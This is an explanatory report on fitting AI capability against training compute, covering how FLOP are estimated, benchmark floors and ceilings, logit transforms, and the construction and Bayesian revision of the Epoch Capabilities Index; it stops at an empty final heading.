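# The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR time horizons as measures for fitting AI capability against compute

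## What fitting capability against compute requires

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the METR time horizon both measure how capable an AI model is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes the index by combining scores from many tests into one scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long a human needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Researchers plot both measures against the computation used to train each model to estimate how much capability increases with extra computation, and how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Estimates of this reduction are rough. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, collects estimates whose error ranges together stretch from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

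### Training compute and its axis

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the number of floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train the final version of a system. This excludes earlier experiments and abandoned runs.

For most language models, training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer doesn't disclose those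 numbers, analysts can multiply chip time by chip speed instead. For an OpenAI image model from 2020, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, multiplies 2,500 chip-days by a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

These quantities span an enormous range. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026, about fifty million times more. On a linear axis one metre long that ends at Astra, Llama 3.1-405B would sit about four centimetres from zero, and every model before 2020 would be indistinguishable from zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is as wide as the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷.

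A straight line on such a plot has a specific meaning: each multiplication of compute by a given factor adds the same amount of capability, wherever on the line it starts. In symbols,

C = k · ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, ln is the natural logarithm, k is the slope of the line and b its height. Multiplying F by ten always adds k · ln 10. Take an invented scale on which a tenfold increase in compute adds ten points. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP then buys ten points for 9 × 10²³ extra operations, and the next ten points cost ten times as many. Steady growth in capability from compute alone needs exponential growth in compute. Developers have in fact supplied it: training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

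### Software progress as a shift of the line

Developers also find better algorithms, data and training methods. Researchers call the combined effect software progress, or often algorithmic progress, and measure it by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same capability. Software progress shifts the whole line on the plot to the left.

Suppose a capability needed 10²⁴ FLOP last year and needs 2.5 × 10²³ now. The efficiency gain, the factor by which the required compute fell over the year, is 4x. A developer can use that gain to reach the same capability with less compute, or to reach a higher capability with the same compute. If it still trains with 10²⁴ FLOP, it gets a result that would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with last year's software. That second figure is its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. If the developer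 also trains with five times as much compute, its effective compute rises twentyfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the idea in a typical current way, multiplying 1.5x a year for better hardware, 2.5x for more spending on hardware and 3x for better algorithms, and rounding the product down to 10x a year.

In the equation, better software raises b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). This factor is sensitive to errors in the slope k, because k is in the denominator of the exponent. If the true slope is a third lower than the estimate, an estimated 4x reduction in compute is actually 8x.

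So the slope has to be accurate, and a line fitted to all models will not give an accurate one. Compute and software improved over the same years, so the slope of that line would include some of the gains from software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the slope, k, from model families, which are sets of models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same algorithms and data. There was enough data for three families, all from Meta.

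Effective compute also assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, which is probably false in at least some important cases. If they are not, the efficiency gain depends on the scale at which one measures it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer on which current language models build. According to Ho's account of the results for Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. One design change thus yields a larger gain as compute increases, and an analyst who looks only at dates will record it as a series of new inventions. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the scale of any frontier model, so the size of the effect at frontier scale is an extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats efficiency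 and training compute as interchangeable, and states that this is valid only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the line of capability against training compute appear to shift left, because the usual count of the student's compute omits the teacher's. But if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not let anyone reach a higher capability with 10²⁵ FLOP, as a true increase in effective compute would.

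### Three facts about each model

Fitting capability against compute requires a training compute figure, a capability score and a release date for every model. Release dates are public, but compute figures are often missing, especially for the strongest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies know the compute totals and could publish them immediately.

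What analysts have in the meantime is uneven, as these entries from Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP show:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and data |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time, from second-hand reports |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Guess from the developer's other models |
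| o3 | No figure | Probably above 10²⁵, given its likely base model and OpenAI's resources |

Epoch AI estimated the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores. It fitted curves of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute it knew, then used the curves to estimate the unknown compute. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates are useless for finding out how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two, and Epoch AI tells users in the documentation to exclude them from such analyses.

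Even the better compute estimates are imprecise relative to what researchers want to measure. Epoch AI gives an error range of threefold either way for estimates it labels "confident", tenfold for "likely" ones and about thirtyfold for "speculative" ones. A threefold error is small on an axis that covers eight orders of magnitude, but it is about as large as a year of software progress on many estimates. Over short intervals, errors can be larger than the trend being measured. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Treating that pair as a trend gives a gain of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold, which Ho offers as an example of how misleading a handful of data points can be.

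Recent disclosures are of limited use. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them "considerably less". This is only an upper bound, so it can't be used to plot a model's capability against its compute. The figure includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Most other companies have published hardly any data on post-training compute, although much recent progress comes from that stage.

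### Why capability is the weak part

Compute is measured in operations, a unit that means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2019, and better disclosure would fix most of the problems with the figures. Capability has no natural unit, and more disclosure would not provide one.

The measure has to cover everything from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to the models of late 2026. No single test covers that range. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better than GPT-1. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, would both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. Ho and colleagues give these examples and estimate that most recent benchmarks are useful for one to two years, though some last a little longer and others only months. Training compute growing at 5x a year increases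 25-fold in two years, so a benchmark with that lifespan can track frontier models across less than 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute, out of the nearly eight between GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra. A line fitted to so short a range is a poor guide to the rest, and scores on the next benchmark start from a different zero point.

### From one fixed level to a common scale

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, was the first well-known study to avoid the problem. It fixed one level of capability and measured how much compute was needed to reach it in each year. The level was set by AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in a test called ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks and calculated the compute each needed to match AlexNet, multiplying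 the operations per picture by the number of pictures seen up to that point. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

They also gave an early definition of effective compute, based on how much compute it would take to scale up the models of 2012, with more data but no new ideas, until they matched the models of 2018. They multiplied a 25x efficiency gain by a 300,000x growth in the largest training runs to estimate that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold over those years. They called this part of the work speculative.

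Comparing networks at a fixed level needs no capability scale, since every network has to reach the same 79.1% score. But it gives information about the line at only one level, a low one that the field had passed years earlier. The method doesn't measure the compute saved when a capability first appears, so Hernandez and Brown thought that 44x was probably too low. The result was also sensitive to small details. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, its score would have been 78.8%, and the estimated gain would have been 30x.

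Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, turned to a quantity that varies smoothly from weak models to strong ones: prediction error on text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Cross-entropy is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Two things recommended the measure. Many papers reported it, and researchers already had formulas, known as scaling laws, for how it falls as models and datasets grow:

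L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is cross-entropy, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. To account for software improvements, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token count for more each year, at a constant exponential rate. They fitted versions of this formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, which spanned more than eight orders of magnitude in compute. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

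Both figures are now dated, since the 2020 figure concerns image recognition and the 2024 figure ends before the first reasoning models. Prediction error also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens and on how much preceding text the model can see. The token splitting made little difference when Ho and colleagues checked, but the amount of preceding text may have mattered a good deal more. The larger reason researchers looked for other measures is that perplexity on ordinary text reflects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The 2024 study deliberately left out later improvements such as finetuning and step-by-step reasoning. In the data that Ho, Denain and colleagues assembled a year later, every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A drop in perplexity from 20 to 18, about what the 2024 study attributes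 to a year of better pretraining software, also doesn't show which tasks the model can now do. Perplexity is still reported, though, and the Anthropic statement that backslashN relays came with new perplexity figures for the company's models.

Most later researchers have wanted a number that reflects performance on tasks and still spans many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues built one by placing dozens of benchmarks on a common scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time, and analysts usually take its logarithm before fitting a line. Ho suggests plotting either the index or the time horizon on the vertical axis. He adds that assuming a straight line "doesn't make that much sense" for benchmark scores themselves.

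## Why raw benchmark scores rarely form straight lines

A raw benchmark score is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly, so it can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Compute has no such limits, so a straight line of score against log compute would eventually go below 0% at one end and above 100% at the other. Real scores bend away from the line well before those points. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle and flat again once the test is too easy.

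### Floors, ceilings and the slope between them

The floor of a benchmark is the score of a model that can't do the task. It is zero on questions that need a written answer, but 25% on questions with four options, because the model can guess. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. These tasks offer between 2 and 19 options, so their floors range from 50% down to about 5%.

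Near the floor of a benchmark, a model can improve a lot while its score barely moves. For example, in Epoch AI's benchmark data, the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 3%, 4% and 10% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The first increase in size, almost ninefold, added one point, and the second, almost sixfold, added six. Yet the smallest version was already nearing the ceiling of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a score of 82%.

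If the answer key has errors, the ceiling is below 100%, because a model that solves every problem correctly still loses marks. The effect can be large even on a carefully made test. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems, yet the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

How steeply a benchmark score rises between its floor and ceiling depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers a question correctly whenever its capability is above that question's threshold. The score is then the share of questions with thresholds below the model's capability. Evenly spaced thresholds would give a straight line from floor to ceiling. Thresholds clustered around a middle value would give an S-curve, which gets steeper as the cluster gets tighter. A test with half easy questions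 and half hard ones would give a plateau halfway up, even if capability rose steadily.

The number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds depends partly on which questions a benchmark happens to include, so a gain of ten points per tenfold increase on one benchmark can't be compared with the same gain on another.

### A worked example

Suppose capability rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute, and that the score on some test is

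score = logistic(2 × (capability − 2)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The 2 in front sets the steepness, and the 2 inside the brackets is the capability at which a model scores 50%. The table gives the scores of five models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before, on the original test and two variants. One variant offers four options per question. The other has five-step problems, where each step is as hard as an original question, and gives credit only if all five steps are right.

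| Capability | Original test | Logit of original score | Four options | Five steps, all required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | −4 | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 11.9% | −2 | 33.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 2 | 91.1% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 4 | 98.7% | 91.3% |

On the original test, a straight line through the scores at capability 0 and 1 predicts 22% for a model at capability 2, which scores 50%. A line through the scores at capability 2 and 3, which are 50% and 88.1%, predicts 126% at capability 4. Capability rises by exactly one unit each time, so both errors come from the score.

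### The logit, and where it fails

If the curve is logistic, there is a simple way to straighten it. The logit of a score s is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

Taking the log-odds of each score undoes the logistic function. The five scores become −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, which lie on a straight line against log compute.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction first. If guessing gives a score of g, then

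corrected score = (s − g) / (1 − g)

rescales the range from chance to perfect so that it runs from 0 to 1. With four options, 33.9% becomes 11.9%, as on the original test. Without the correction, the logits of the four-option scores rise by 0.4, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.0, and an analyst would see progress speeding up when it was steady.

Correcting for guessing doesn't remove the noise in scores near chance. On 100 four-option questions, a score of 26.3% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the weakest model in the table can't be distinguished from one that guesses. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 4,000 questions. If the model is unlucky and scores 24%, its corrected score is negative and has no logit. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) handled this by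 leaving out every model within five points of chance when they fitted their main curves.

Near 0% and 100%, small errors in the score also become large errors in the inferred compute. On the original test, reading a score of 50% as 48% changes the inferred compute by about 10%, while reading 98.2% as 96.2% changes it by a factor of 2.4.

A few bad questions similarly distort scores near the top, and adding more questions of the same quality doesn't help. Suppose that 2% of the answer key is wrong. No model can score above 98%, so no logit can exceed 3.9. A model with capability 4 gets a logit of 3.2 instead of 4, and a model with capability 6 gets 3.8 instead of 6. On a plot, returns to compute would appear to have fallen sharply.

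### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, have risen from near the bottom of the range to near the top in little more than a year. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. The best score then was about 5%.

Scores at that level are mostly noise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists xAI's Grok 4 at 2%, plus or minus 2 percentage points, which is one problem out of 48. Eight of the 48 attempts had connection errors, and Epoch AI generally counted such attempts as wrong. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, so it solved only four of them in both runs.

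李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026. The corrected version of the test has 41 private problems, so Astra solved 40. The logit of that score is 3.7. One more mistake would have lowered the logit to 3.0, and a perfect score would have made it infinite. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra later solved the last problem that no model had solved.

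The rise from 5% to 97.6% in those fourteen months can safely show only that models improved enormously. The difference is about 6.6 logits, but that figure depends on two or three solved problems at the low end and a single unsolved problem at the high end. The test also changed in between, since Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Astra's near-perfect score gives a lower limit on its mathematical capability and almost no information about how far above that limit it is.

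### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2022 several research groups described "emergent abilities" on tasks where small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On one arithmetic task, for example, scores rose abruptly only above about 10²² FLOP of training compute. If capability really moves in jumps, no transformation of the score will produce a line one can extrapolate.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. If a model gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. A steady rise in p then looks like a sudden rise in the score. In the last column of the table above, tenfold more compute takes the score from 3.1% to 53.0%, after two models that appeared to score zero.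 Taking the logit doesn't straighten this curve either, because the bottom is still much too steep.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As model size increased, performance on the longer answers jumped under all-or-nothing scoring, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were rescored by how many tokens were wrong. They also generated more test questions, and every model then scored above chance even under all-or-nothing scoring. The smaller models had looked incapable because the original test was too short to include their rare successes.

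Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of jumps. Over 92% of the jumps another researcher had labelled by hand appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. When Schaeffer's team rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models' scores had jumped, using the probabilities the models gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

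They didn't claim that real jumps never happen, and later experiments suggest that some do. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the right answer as well as plain accuracy. Both measures started to improve only after the models' prediction error on text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

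The last two results come from small models, and it's unclear how much they apply to frontier ones. Still, the metric explanation probably accounts for many of the early reports of jumps, but not all. Whether or not a jump comes from the metric, anyone fitting a line can learn almost nothing about where it will occur from the scores of models below it.

### How well compute predicts scores

In 2024, David Owen made an influential attempt to predict benchmark scores from compute, using publicly available language models. According to Kearns, Owen subtracted the chance score to allow for guessing and found that a logistic curve in log compute was the most accurate form, while straight lines did poorly. Ho and colleagues draw on the same work to warn that forecasts are especially hard before a model family reaches the steep part of the curve. Another difficulty is that Owen pooled models from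 different developers, who don't all get the same capability from the same compute.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, removed that difficulty by training the models themselves. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test they kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed and used the curve

−ln(Q) = A / F^α

where Q is the score, corrected for guessing where necessary, F is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is also an S-curve. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest, on GSM8K, was 5.6.

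The curve resembles a logistic curve near the ceiling but drops much faster towards the floor. Two analysts, one using each curve, could therefore fit the middle of the same data equally well but disagree about how capable the weakest models are.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, plotting scores against prediction error on text instead of compute. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on small details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options.

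These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden S-shaped improvement as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate, so an S-curve would probably fit more than 39% of tasks. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, controlled the training recipe and dropped models near chance, so an error of two points is close to a best case. Researchers who compare public models have to work with many different recipes, and often with rough compute figures. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions another recent result, a two-parameter law that fits scores directly to compute, again on the condition that the task is above chance.

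### From single scores to composites

One response is to combine scores from several benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) does this for 77 models from 21 families, using standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

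The first component alone captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all the tests, and Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. They then compared the components with training compute, one family at a time:

S = θ · ln F + ν

This is the straight line that estimates of software progress need, with a component S measuring capability and a separate slope θ and height ν for each family. The first component fitted it well, with an R² above 0.9 within families (1 is a perfect fit). Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

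A composite helps because its tests differ in difficulty. While scores on one test are still near their minimum, another test may be on the steep part of its curve, and the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. But an R² above 0.9 is weaker evidence of a straight line than it seems, because a family often has only three to five models of different sizes, as Ruan and colleagues note. In the worked example, the five original scores come from a perfect S-curve, yet a straight line through them has an R² of 0.96 and predicts a score of 131% for the next model.

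Kearns's more basic objection is that the first component may mostly be a proxy for model size. If so, it would correlate with compute regardless of how well it measured capability. The method also doesn't account for measurement error, so the peculiarities of a particular test can distort the capability estimate. Kearns tested an alternative that separates out such errors on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, and it more accurately predicted scores on tests left out of the fit.

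The composite is still a weighted average of raw scores, so it flattens out when its tests saturate. It also works only if nearly every model has taken nearly every test. Ho and colleagues instead give each benchmark its own logistic curve on a shared scale, so models can take different tests and harder tests can take over as older ones saturate.

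## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues published in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. The method is based on item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. These methods infer students' ability and questions' difficulty together from test results, even when the students sat different exams. Ho and colleagues used AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

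### The equation

The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = logistic(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. In the worked example above, the original test had a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2, and the capabilities were given in advance. With real data, analysts have only the scores and must estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them.

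A model with a given index value can score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on an early version of FrontierMath, which is much harder.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145 on the public scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models close to 145 better, while WeirdML still gives some information about models far above or below that level.

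### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose two tests, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 1, and Easy has a difficulty of 0. Model A took only Easy, model C took only Hard, and model B took both. The scores in brackets are predictions for tests the model didn't take.

| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | (12%) | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

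A's score of 73% on Easy has a logit of 1, so A is one unit above Easy's difficulty of 0 and has a capability of 1. B's 88% on Easy has a logit of 2, so B has a capability of 2. B's 27% on Hard has a logit of −1, so Hard is one unit above B, at 3. C's 73% on Hard puts C one unit above Hard, at 4. C is therefore three units more capable than A, although they have no test in common.

The example assumed that Hard's slope was 1. If it were 2, the same four scores would put Hard at 2.5 and C at 3, and B's results alone can't show which slope is right. Testing A on Hard would settle this, because A would be expected to score 12% if the slope is 1 and 5% if it is 2. Each benchmark therefore needs scores from several models that were also tested on other benchmarks, preferably models of quite different capability.

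### The original fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use a consistent setup, and the rest came from outside sources. To keep enough overlap, they kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. In the main analysis, they also left out data from before 2023, which was sparse.

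The fit adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It also penalizes large parameter values, a technique called regularization, to discourage extreme estimates based on few scores. The model has 253 free parameters, with about five scores per parameter.

The predictions had an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about equally well, with an overall R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. The data therefore support some S-like shape but don't determine exactly how it bends, which matters most for the weakest and strongest models.

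### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the equation uses only the difference between the two. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 while dividing all slopes by 10 doesn't change them either. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has a capability of 2.65.

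The public index sets its scale with two models instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The GPT-5 anchor is the model at medium reasoning effort, according to a comment under the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Score differences are meaningful relative to the 20-point gap between the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but ratios are not, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. The scale has no maximum.

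The choice of unit doesn't affect estimates of software progress. The yearly efficiency gain is exp(Δb / k), and changing the unit multiplies Δb and k by the same number. An analyst can use either scale as long as Δb and k come from the same fit.

### The index in late 2026

The public index now uses more data than the paper did. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. METR's time horizons were not in the original fit but are now one of the inputs, so agreement between the two measures is no longer entirely independent evidence for either.

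Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects multiple-choice scores for guessing. If it knows how many questions are faulty, it also rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. It estimates that 40% of the questions in the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 are faulty, so a raw score of 30% counts as 50%.

In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI changed how the index is calculated (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). They kept the equation but replaced the earlier fit with a Bayesian model. The earlier method looked for one best set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, whereas the new one starts from very loose assumptions about these numbers and draws thousands of sets that are plausible given the scores. An AI model's published value is its average over all the sets, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and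 highest 5% of its values.

The Bayesian model also treats noise differently. Least squares gives a five-point miss the same weight everywhere on the curve. But a score can't vary much when it is already near 0% or 100%, so the new model uses

standard deviation = 2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the noise level of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected 50%, 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. The fit estimates σ_b separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks have less influence on the result.

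Switching to the Bayesian version moved values by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The treatment of uncertainty changed more. Ho and colleagues had drawn their error bars by moving one model's capability until the fit got 5% worse, which gives a range but no probability. With the Bayesian version, Epoch AI can count how often one model ranks above another across the plausible sets. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

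The intervals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 show no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 130 and 150 in every set. Any uncertainty about the true distance between the two appears in other models' intervals instead, and has a larger effect the further a model is from both.

Perfect scores are another weak point. The new model's noise distribution doesn't allow a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22. Tim H (2026) raised this problem within two weeks of the switch, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

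### Growth over time

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast frontier capability was rising by fitting a line through the models that set a capability record when they came out. The slope was 0.55 original units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's rise at that rate is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The rate doesn't depend heavily on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period made more difference, as adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

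On the public scale, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The figure for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. Conversion between the scales is only rough because the data and the periods differ. Based on the original values for the two anchor models, 0.55 units would be 13 to 16 points, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

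Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. A line rising by 14 points a year from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, would have reached about 167 by then. Bogaart and colleagues also put Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend, but note that it is only one model.

The uncertainty in individual scores is large compared with a few months of progress. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, and five points is about four months of growth at the recent rate. This uncertainty hardly affects trends over two years, but it greatly affects comparisons between models released a few months apart and compute slopes estimated from a family of three or four models.

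### What the index offers for fits against compute

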